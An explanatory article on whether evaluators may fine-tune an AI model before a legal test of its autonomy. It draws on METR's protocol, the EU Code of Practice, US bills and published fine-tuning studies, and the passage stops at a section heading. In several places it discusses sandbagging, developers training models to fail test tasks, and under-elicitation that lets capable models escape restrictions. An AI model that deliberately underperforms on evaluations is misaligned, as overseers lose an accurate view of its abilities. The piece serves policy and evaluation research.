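# Fine-tuning an AI model before a legal test of its autonomy

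## What is at stake in fine-tuning a model before an autonomy test?

An autonomy test is a set of tasks, with a pass mark, used to decide whether an AI model legally counts as able to act on its own over many steps. The evaluator gives the model a goal, a computer and tools such as a command line and a web browser, then counts the tasks it finishes without help. A model that works step by step towards a goal in this way is called an agent.

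A model may finish few tasks in an autonomy test as its developer delivers it, but many more after a little further training on agent work. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. A law that relies on an autonomy test has to settle whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model before scoring starts.

### Why limits on AI need such a test

Some proposals would allow powerful AI as long as it remains a tool under human control. In *Keep the Future Human*, for example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of these properties can remain what he calls Tool AI, under lighter rules. The rules for a capable general model therefore depend heavily on whether it is also autonomous. If it is, its developer would need official approval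 of a safety plan before training, instead of only having to register. The developer would also face strict liability, which means being liable for harm without proof of fault. Developers of "passive" systems would not face strict liability.

Engineers can check Aguirre's other main limit, a cap on computing power, just by counting the operations that go into a model. Because they can't count autonomy that way, someone has to give the model tasks and watch what it does.

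His definitions also reach past the model as delivered. A passive system must have very little ability to carry out complex tasks alone "even under modest modification", and strong autonomy covers any system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks. Similar wording has reached Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, which is a different target from autonomy but raises the same difficulty. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, apply the ban to a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across a broad range of tasks. (The report in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives a shorter definition, without the words about modification.)

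Fine-tuning is an obvious candidate for an easy modification, but neither proposal quantifies "easy" or "modest". Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If he is right, a loose reading of "easily" would cover nearly every strong general model, while a strict reading would exclude models that a few days' work could make autonomous.

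One possible test is the example protocol for measuring autonomy published by METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. It grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Level n covers tasks that take 4^n to 4^(n+1) minutes, so level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes. The evaluator averages the model's success rate within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and converts the total into a "horizon" of H = 4^L / 60 hours. For example, a model that succeeds 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time on levels 0 to 4, and never on higher levels, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

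METR chose a continuous score over a single threshold, partly so that people could see when a model was approaching dangerous capabilities. A statute also needs a threshold to determine who is restricted. In 2024, METR declined to recommend a general scale for matching scores to precautions because it considered the science too young. It offered only what it called a very conservative bound, that a substantial risk of catastrophe seemed unlikely below a horizon of one hour. This leaves the choice of threshold largely to legislators.

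No statute now in force appears to contain a test with a fixed set of tasks and a score at which legal restrictions begin. Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence, in force since 18 January 2026 according to EY (2025), sounds similar because it sorts systems into grades of autonomy. At the low grade, as the lawyer Yekaterina Khamidullina summarises it, the algorithm only prepares options for a person. At the high grade, according to the text reproduced on the legal site Zakonpravo, a person cannot correct or cancel the system's decisions. These grades depend much more on how someone has set up the system than on its ability. A weak program without an override could therefore rank as highly autonomous, while a very capable agent with a stop button ranked as medium.

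American bills mostly select models by the computing power used to build them. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets the threshold for "advanced" systems at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither chamber's version has become law. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing, also triggered by a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, mentions a varying "level of autonomy" only in its definition of an AI model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers how developers evaluate their models but sets no legal pass mark for autonomy.

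As The Standard describes it, the House bill would pause advanced development until a new federal department had its rules in place, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Read literally, that would bar evaluators from fine-tuning a covered system for a test, unless the final text made an exception.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of a finished model, using a smaller and more selective dataset. *Agent-FLAN (2024)*, a paper on training agents, describes the aim as adapting the model to specific tasks so that its output meets expectations. Better prompts and tools can also raise a score, without changing the weights. All three are forms of elicitation, an evaluator's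 attempt to get the best performance a model is capable of.

Fine-tuning by imitation starts from recorded runs. A recorded run is the full sequence of steps that a model or a person took on one task. *AgentTuning* (2023) writes it as (u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ), where each u is what the model receives (an instruction, or the result of its last command) and each a is the response. A reward between 0 and 1 records how far the run completed the task, so that an evaluator can discard the bad ones. Training then nudges the weights to make each recorded response more probable, given everything that came before it. In symbols, it lowers the sum

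−Σ log p(aᵢ | u₁, a₁, …, uᵢ).

The runs need not come from people. *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs* (2024) used OpenAI's commercial models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate runs for training much smaller models. There is also no standard number of runs. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 50,000 from 16 tasks for *AgentBank*, which was a research project in itself and far more than most people would call a modest modification.

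In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The grade can come at the end or along the way. *ATLaS* (2025) surveys methods including one that lets agents improve through feedback from their environment with less human supervision, and another that gives feedback on each step. An evaluator who uses reinforcement learning needs a reliable scorer and enough computing time, but no examples of good work. The model may also find methods that nobody has written down, which makes it harder to tell afterwards what the training contributed.

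Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which the paper on low-parameter models used, is a common way to avoid this. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Engineers can attach or remove this small correction, called an adapter. Modifying a model this way is cheap, though good training data may still be expensive.

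What the evaluator trains the model on matters at least as much as the method. General agent tuning trains the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, without targeting the kind of task in the test. The minimum in the elicitation guidelines that accompany METR's protocol is "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, and general agency". Task-specific fine-tuning uses the kind of task the test will score. If the test consists mostly of repairing broken servers, the evaluator trains the model on other broken servers.

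The two kinds of tuning are harder to separate in practice than by definition. *AgentRefine* (2025) found that earlier agent tuning improved performance on the kinds of task in the training data but hardly carried over to new ones. Even small changes, such as a different description of the available actions, worsened the performance of models trained on ordinary runs. *Agent-FLAN* points to one cause, which is that a model can fail to grasp the reasoning in its training data when that reasoning is presented in a rigid format. An evaluator may therefore intend to do general tuning but end up with something narrower. Only scores on unfamiliar tasks can show whether the tuning was general.

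### Two ways to get the wrong answer

A capable model may pass as harmless because the evaluator did too little to bring out its abilities. This is called under-elicitation, and it means that the model scores below what it could reach with modest further effort. METR's guidelines list failures that have little to do with ability. A model may refuse on ethical grounds, claim that it cannot use the internet when it can, do part of the job and suggest that someone else finish it, or stop to wait for a confirmation that will not come. METR calls such failures "spurious" because a little training data or a bug fix would remove them. Some come from habits that are useful in a chat product, such as checking with the user before going on, but that cause the model to fail a task it must finish alone.

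The developer may well profit from this error, since its model escapes the restrictions, while other people suffer the harm the model later causes. METR's protocol stresses that the model needs no harmful aims of its own to cause that harm, because a thief could steal the weights and fine-tune the model to do it. If the developer has published the weights, nobody has to steal them. Rival firms that elicited their own models honestly also lose out, because they have duties that the developer of the under-tested model avoids.

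The opposite error is to fail a harmless model because of an ability that the evaluator gave it. The crudest way to cause this error is to train the model on the answers, and METR's guidelines rule out fine-tuning on solutions to the test tasks. Practice on closely related tasks could have a milder version of the same effect. This error hurts the developer first. Sanders and Casar, for example, would punish violations of their ban with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Customers lose a useful product. The error also undermines the policy, because if a determined evaluator can make almost any model fail, a company gains nothing by building a deliberately passive one, and the incentive that Aguirre wants to create disappears.

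Trying too hard to correct one error tends to produce the other. METR acknowledges in its overview of these materials that its own procedure can give a score that is too low, if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a recognisable failure, or too high, if the evaluator wrongly dismisses a real limitation as spurious.

How much of each error a law can tolerate depends on what happens when a model fails the test. METR recommended very cautious thresholds because it expected the usual response to be a pause and a better evaluation, so a false alarm would only cause some delay. A criminal statute leaves no such room for false alarms. But Aguirre observes that a deployed system is exceedingly difficult to roll back, so a model that wrongly passes may be impossible to recall by the time anyone notices.

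### An invented case

The statute and both models in this example are invented. The statute restricts any model that completes at least 50 of 100 computer tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours. METR's examples of work in this range include replicating a machine-learning paper and building a strong program for a board game. The version of Model A that its developer delivers completes 20 of the tasks. The evaluator then fine-tunes a copy on 300 recorded runs of other tasks, and the copy completes 58.

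The evaluator also gives the same training to model B, a control model that shows how much the training alone can add.

| | As delivered | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| Control model B | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Pass mark | 50 | 50 | |

Chance could explain B's gain of four points, but not A's gain of 38. If the 100 tasks are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 58 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten points either way, and that range includes the pass mark.

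The question is whether model A's score of 20 before fine-tuning or its score of 58 afterward should decide whether the statute applies to it. The developer can argue that its product scores 20, below the statutory mark of 50, and that the evaluator built the model that scored 58. The evaluator can reply that 300 examples are not many and that model B's score barely changed with the same examples, so A must already have had the ability. But B's result shows only how the training affected B. The table is consistent with two explanations. A may have had a latent ability that it did not show under ordinary prompting, or it may have learned a new ability from the 300 examples because it learns faster than B.

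## What do present rules and evaluators allow?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists fine-tuning as one way to prepare a model for a dangerous-capability test. The main American state laws leave the choice of method to the developer. Several large developers report testing versions of their models that refuse fewer requests, but they do not report training a model on tasks like those in the test. Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that only lets them send it requests. With that access, they could not have done the fine-tuning in the invented case, even if the rules allowed it.

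### The legal force of the European Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The Code is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

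The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show compliance. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they would have to show compliance another way for any model the Act covers. Under the safety and security chapter's stated objectives, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

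The Commission's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access through a programming interface (API) or other suitable technical means. The article does not mention fine-tuning, and it leaves the detailed arrangements to further Commission rules. "Other suitable technical means" could include a facility for fine-tuning, but a developer might well contest that reading.

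The Code has no autonomy test, but it lists the capability "to operate autonomously" as a possible source of systemic risk, and it requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. Its rules on elicitation would therefore often apply to a test of agent abilities.

### What the Code lets an evaluator change

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The definition is not limited to abilities the model already has, so even if model A learned something new from its 300 examples, that alone would not put the training outside it. It matters more whether anyone outside the test is likely to get the same result.

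Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The appendix's examples of suitable techniques are allowing the model more computing time per task, changing the limits on its use, improving its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs it as an agent), refining the prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

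The wording suggests that fine-tuning is optional. Under the chapter's glossary, a list introduced with "including" is a minimum, but Appendix 3.2 introduces the techniques with "such as", which the glossary does not define.

Two further duties could make fine-tuning necessary in some cases. Signatories must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under assessment could. Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. If the developer publishes the weights, an evaluator who only improves the prompts does less than a capable criminal could. If the developer keeps the weights secret and sells no fine-tuning service, it can argue that its security makes it unlikely that a criminal would fine-tune the model.

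Neither duty specifies how much the evaluator should fine-tune. The chapter's security rules define one class of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Appendix 3.2 has no such figures for the examples, computing power or skill available to someone who fine-tunes a model. It therefore sets no tuning budget, meaning a limit on the resources the evaluator may use for fine-tuning. It also does not distinguish general agent tuning from task-specific fine-tuning.

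The term "state of the art" might supply a standard over time. The glossary defines it as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers accept as best practice, so a developer could not defend a prompt-only test merely by showing that its competitors use one too. But evaluators would first have to agree on where the forefront is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has called for shared elicitation practices and offers a checklist as a start.

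Fine-tuning comes up again in Appendix 3.3 for a different purpose. There the evaluator attacks the model's safeguards, for example by training it to stop refusing, to find out whether they hold. A model can lose its refusals in this way without getting any better at agent tasks. (The glossary also counts fine-tuned versions among the versions of a model, which bears on whether the trained copy is still the system under test.)

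### Keeping the test out of the training data

Appendix 3.1 requires scientific and technical rigour, including internal validity. A test has internal validity when its results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, without flaws in method that could undermine them. The glossary lists ways to show this, including "preventing use of test data in training". Before training begins, an evaluator can set some tasks aside for scoring. The evaluator can also exclude files that contain canary strings, which are unique markers that test authors add so that developers can filter the files out of training data.

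Under the Code, keeping test data out of training is therefore an example of good evidence, not a firm rule like METR's ban on training with test solutions. A less strict approach may be enough for the Code because the developer runs many of the tests itself and has little reason to inflate a score that counts against it. If a statute had a regulator do the fine-tuning, the developer would want a firmer rule.

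The example also covers only the test data itself. An evaluator could split 200 server-repair tasks at random, train the model on half and score it on the other half. The model would not have trained on any of the test tasks, but the two halves might still share the same few faults and fixes.

Other items on the glossary's list would help show what the fine-tuning contributed. They include large enough samples, controls for confounding variables, and repeated runs under different conditions. In the invented case, the scores of models A and B before and after the same training would be evidence of this kind. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. The description must cover results and strategies, so the Office should be able to find out whether and how the developer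 fine-tuned the model.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

Under Appendix 3.4, an evaluation team, whether internal or external, needs adequate access to the model for its tests. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activity, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list also includes gradients, which are used in training to calculate how to change each weight. It does not mention permission to change the weights, which fine-tuning requires.

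According to the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat its runs, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. Such bugs and refusals are close to what METR calls spurious failures.

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. Developers can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They can also go ahead without outside evaluators if an early search finds nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the added uncertainty. Among other things, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially.

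An outside evaluator could argue that this package includes fine-tuning. Access has to be adequate for tests that meet all of Appendix 3, and if state-of-the-art elicitation requires fine-tuning, a team that cannot fine-tune cannot meet that standard. The developer could reply that the list of access is long and specific but omits fine-tuning, and that the appendix requires signatories to consider the security risks of deeper access. It could also offer to do the fine-tuning itself and hand over the result.

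The developer's argument fits the text better. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but it requires the detailed forms of access only "as appropriate", and under its glossary ordinary best practice can be appropriate. The Code may therefore require fine-tuning without requiring that an outsider do it. This would be a serious weakness in an autonomy test, because the company that benefits from a low score would control the work meant to raise it.

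### Laws outside Europe

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois' SB 315 focus on what developers must disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, summarises the three laws' reporting duties together in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and what else it did to follow its own safety framework.

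These reporting duties do not mention elicitation or fine-tuning. A developer could meet them whether it tested the model as delivered or after months of fine-tuning. SB 53 does mention fine-tuning in its definition of a frontier model, where the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning counts towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That provision helps determine which models the law covers and does not set out how to test them.

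SB 315 comes closer to requiring a check on methods. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the obligations attached to their safety frameworks, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. If a developer's framework included a commitment to fine-tune models before testing, the auditor could check that the developer had done so, but otherwise the auditor would have no rule on fine-tuning to apply.

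China has no binding national rules that explicitly address the risks of frontier models or how to assess them, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What developers report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reporting on their elicitation methods. It found no reported methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 came closest to describing task-specific fine-tuning. It mentioned custom post-training, which is extra training after the model's main training. OpenAI gave the example of a version that does not refuse harmful requests, but did not specify which tests had used it.

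By July 2026 the Institute could list some elicitation for five companies out of nine.

| Developer and model | More attempts or computing time | Agent tools and scaffolding | Version that refuses less | Training on tasks like the test's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | None listed | None listed |
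| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None listed | None listed | Yes | None listed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The Future of Life Institute collected this evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the table leaves out models released since then. The institute also relied on what companies had published or disclosed, so it may have missed cases where a developer fine-tuned a model on similar tasks without reporting it.

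The versions that refuse less, often called "helpful-only" models, have had little or no training to turn down harmful requests. Using one in an autonomy test would prevent refusals, but it would not stop a model from repeatedly asking for confirmation or handling its tools badly. General agent tuning might fix those problems, but none of the nine entries mentions it as a step before testing.

Some developers acknowledge that their scores are minimums. OpenAI describes its evaluations of GPT-5.5's ability to do AI research as a lower bound, and Meta does the same for some chemical and biological tests that it ran without external tools. Model A's score of 20 was also a minimum. A minimum is enough to trigger safeguards, since a worrying score remains worrying if the true figure is higher, but it is a poor basis for exempting a model.

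A developer's own decision about autonomy may not depend on a task score. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of AI research tasks but did not use the results to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold for automated research. It relied instead on the trend in a general index of capabilities, and on the judgement of the officer responsible for its safety framework about whether the model could replace research staff. Fine-tuning the model before the tasks would have had no direct effect on that decision, but it could change the outcome under a statute with a pass mark.

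### How much access outsiders get

The most access OpenAI and Meta gave outside evaluators to their 2026 models was an API to a helpful-only version or to a base model, which has not had the later training that makes a model refuse requests. Google offered an API with the safety filters switched off. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7, along with the model's full written reasoning for some tests. The comparison lists no fine-tuning access for any of the four companies' models.

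Evaluators also had less time than the Code's 20 business days, or four working weeks. At both OpenAI and Google, the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. The Future of Life Institute had recorded between three and five weeks for an earlier Google model. Even four weeks is little time to collect training examples, tune the model, check for errors and repeat the test.

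Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access to a model into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers. They may also get its written reasoning, a helpful-only version and the ability to turn safety filters on or off, but they cannot fine-tune the model. This level is the easiest to secure, though a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack.

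Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its workings, such as the probability of each possible next word. An evaluator with this access could train model A on the 300 recorded runs. The security risks are greater because those probabilities can reveal details of the model's design that the developer wants to keep secret. Criminals could also use the training data, or any method the evaluator found for getting round safeguards, if either leaked.

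White-box access adds a full view of the model's internal calculations and the freedom to choose the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Grey-box access is enough to train a model to imitate recorded runs, because that uses a standard loss function. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks would probably need white-box access, unless the developer offered such training as a service. White-box access carries the most serious risk, since an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators using it on a closed model.

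They think developers can manage most of these risks. An evaluator can supply training data and test the fine-tuned copy through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can also invite evaluators on site, give them accounts that expire, log what they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. These measures take staff time, which developers may not have just before a release.

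Charnock and colleagues equate grey-box access with the state of the art under the Code. They consider it "clearly within reach" for leading developers, citing OpenAI's provision of fine-tuning on custom datasets in 2023 as a precedent. But they treat black-box access as the minimum that the Code requires, suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. On their reading, a developer can sometimes comply without letting any outsider fine-tune its model, although they accept that others may interpret the Code differently. They also report that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users have it, since otherwise a paying customer could do more to the model than the person checking its safety.

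Third-party evaluators may soon get more access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding such evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company, on its own machines, pose less of a security problem than remote ones, but they would still need the developer's permission to train a copy of the model.

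## Why fine-tune before testing, and how much does it change the score?

The main argument for fine-tuning a model before an autonomy test is that anyone who holds or steals its weights can fine-tune it later. An evaluator who tests only the delivered version will therefore underestimate the danger. The law restricts models that someone could easily make autonomous, as well as those that already are.

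The case for fine-tuning first also depends on how much it changes the score. If it added only a point or two, a regulator could skip it and save the money. Published gains range from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. They tend to be largest when the model has had little agent training or when the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks.

### Should the law look past the delivered model?

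Aguirre's definitions and the Sanders–Casar bill both cover systems that someone can easily modify, so both would cover Model A in the invented case. A legislature could choose a narrower rule and regulate only the version customers receive, which would leave Model A unrestricted until somebody released its stronger version.

The narrower rule is weak because the person who makes the stronger version may be a thief or an anonymous user, who would ignore its duties. The original developer is often the last party a regulator can reach before the weights spread. This is a good reason to prefer the broader rule, although it makes developers responsible for other people's changes.

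METR's elicitation guidelines give three reasons for testing an enhanced model. People may modify the model if its developer publishes the weights, if someone steals them, or if employees have access to them. Even when the weights are secure, users may find prompts and tools that bring out more ability than the evaluator saw. And the developer may have adjusted the model so that it fails the tasks in the test but keeps most of the underlying ability. METR had not run a full evaluation by these guidelines when it wrote them, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

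### Who could do the fine-tuning?

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of such a release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning.

Even a test with fine-tuning may underestimate an open-weight model, because methods keep improving after the release and nobody can take the weights back. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that a developer probably cannot assemble a team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community. A score below the pass mark would show only that the evaluator could not reach the mark with the methods available at the time. The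 usual remedy is a safety margin, which METR's example protocol recommends.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers but let customers fine-tune a copy through an API. This still poses a threat, but the service limits what customers can do. When METR studied OpenAI's models in 2024, the fine-tuning service offered only training on examples, without reinforcement learning, and probably adjusted only a small part of each model. METR thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially better results. An evaluator who uses the same service can show what customers could achieve, but not what someone who stole the weights could achieve.

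The developer can also screen the training data or close the service. Redwood Research argues that as long as the weights stay secure, a developer can repeat its tests as fine-tuning methods improve and respond if the model becomes dangerous. A developer that has published the weights can repeat the tests too, but it can do little if they show that the model has become dangerous.

If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, only employees and people who steal the weights can modify the model. Good security then makes misuse by outsiders a much weaker reason to fine-tune before testing. However, METR notes that the company may still train the model further between rounds of testing.

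METR's other two reasons apply even if nobody steals the weights. When millions of people use a model, some of them will find prompts that the evaluator missed. Fine-tuning is a rough substitute for their experimenting, though it could overstate what users can get from the model if the training adds an ability that no prompt would have brought out. The worry about a rigged model may be greater under a statute, because a developer whose model would otherwise be restricted has a strong motive to train it to fail the sort of task in the test. This trick is less likely to work if the evaluator retrains the model.

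### Limits on people and limits on the model

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of an evaluator's elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could achieve by modifying or using the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most that the model itself might do in conditions the test did not reproduce.

For the human limit, the evaluators stand in for the attackers, so the estimate is sound if they are at least as capable. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined. The European Code's rule on matching likely misusers follows the same logic. A statute would also have to specify which attackers the test should represent, so that the evaluators get at least as much labour, data and computing power as those attackers would have.

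The limit on the model's own behaviour is harder to estimate. A model may do badly in a test because it avoids harmful tasks, imitates how a person would do the work when it has better methods, or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). An input in ordinary use could then prompt much more capable behaviour, and an agent that runs for weeks on a company's systems will receive many inputs that no evaluator tried.

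Redwood considers two ways to deal with this. The evaluator can prompt a helpful-only version of the model, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous kind of task and score it on separate examples. Training a model to be helpful on a wide range of requests should remove a bad habit that appears across all of them, but it may leave one that appears only on a few important tasks. For that kind of habit, Redwood turns to fine-tuning on the tasks themselves.

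The distinction matters most for closed models. Good security addresses the risk that outsiders will modify the model, but it doesn't affect what the model might do by itself. A law could therefore excuse a well-guarded model from fine-tuning if it covers only thieves and hostile customers, but not if it also covers unexpected behaviour by the model.

### GPT-4 before and after its agent training

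In March 2024 METR published one of the first measurements of how much post-training adds to agent performance. The models are now old, but the study is still useful because METR had access to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to a leading commercial model.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing servers, building small web services, estimating quantities and answering difficult science questions. It did not use any of these tasks when developing its own agents. It ran each model in a simple scaffold, with a generous limit of 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task.

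In the same scaffold, the text-prediction version of GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%. METR got about as large a gain by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent.

METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's version. It added tools for browsing and editing files, rewrote the prompts, and trained a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of six points, so METR did not count the difference as statistically significant.

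METR took the result as support for the basic fine-tuning that its guidelines set as a minimum. It suggested, more tentatively, that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done that fine-tuning well.

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the text-prediction version, so it may have overestimated the gain from OpenAI's training. It also chose some tasks because its agents could already make progress on them, which may have widened the gaps between versions. But METR never fine-tuned the agent on human demonstrations, so it may have missed a large further improvement. The 25-point gain came from a leading company's full commercial post-training, so it is weak evidence of what an evaluator could achieve with a modest budget.

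### Small sets of recorded runs

Later researchers got gains of similar size from much less data. All of them trained open-weight models to imitate recorded runs.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 491 successful runs by two stronger commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each run, the model fixed a real problem that users had reported in a piece of software. The test, SWE-bench, involves the same kind of work on different software projects.

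*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78 runs, which four doctoral students recorded while working with GPT-5 on software and research projects. The runs were long, averaging about 42,000 tokens. The main test was AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-stage projects in the same two fields.

In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents break working software installations, for example by corrupting a system library. Strong models then repaired the damage, and the researchers kept 291 of the successful repairs. They tested on Terminal-Bench 1.0, a set of 80 command-line tasks that includes a lot of similar repair work.

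| Study | Model (number of weights) | Recorded runs | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 491 | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5 (355 billion) | 78 | AgencyBench | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | GLM-4.5 (355 billion) | 78 | Average of seven other scores | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3 (32 billion) | 291 | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 10.3 | 32.4 |
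| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3 (235 billion) | 291 | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 25.0 | 39.5 |

The two rows for GLM-4.5 show how much the choice of test matters. With a pass mark of 50%, fine-tuning on the 78 runs would move the model from a fail to a pass on AgencyBench, but it would still fail on the average of the other seven scores, which cover customer service, programming and scientific computing.

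AgencyBench was unusually close to the training data. Several of the same researchers built it, and they recorded the training runs in the same command-line program that they used for the test. Their illustration of a user's request, building the board game Gomoku in stages, is also one of the ten AgencyBench projects. None of this proves that the model trained on test answers, but the gain of 28 points is weak evidence of a general improvement. (The paper reports a higher average after training, 57.2%, for the wider comparison. That average includes AgencyBench, and the scores in the paper's own columns come to only about 49% even with AgencyBench added.)

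*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. Trained agents improved substantially on new tasks in a familiar environment. In unfamiliar environments, the benefit depended on what the agent had to know, what it could observe and which actions it could take.

Lin and colleagues also trained the models on 48,000 recorded runs of ordinary software engineering, a related kind of work. Their results help to separate the effect of broad training from the effect of training aimed at the test.

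| Training | Qwen3, 32 billion (%) | Qwen3, 235 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 25.0 |
| 48,000 software engineering runs | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| 291 repair runs | 32.4 | 39.5 |
| Both | 38.9 | 46.1 |

For the larger model, the 48,000 related runs added 3.6 points, or about three tasks on this test, while the 291 repair runs added 14.5 points. An evaluator allowed to use only general agent tuning could therefore miss most of the gain from task-specific tuning. The repair runs brought large improvements in system administration, security and debugging, but the smaller model still struggled with games and scientific computing.

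### More training does not always raise the score

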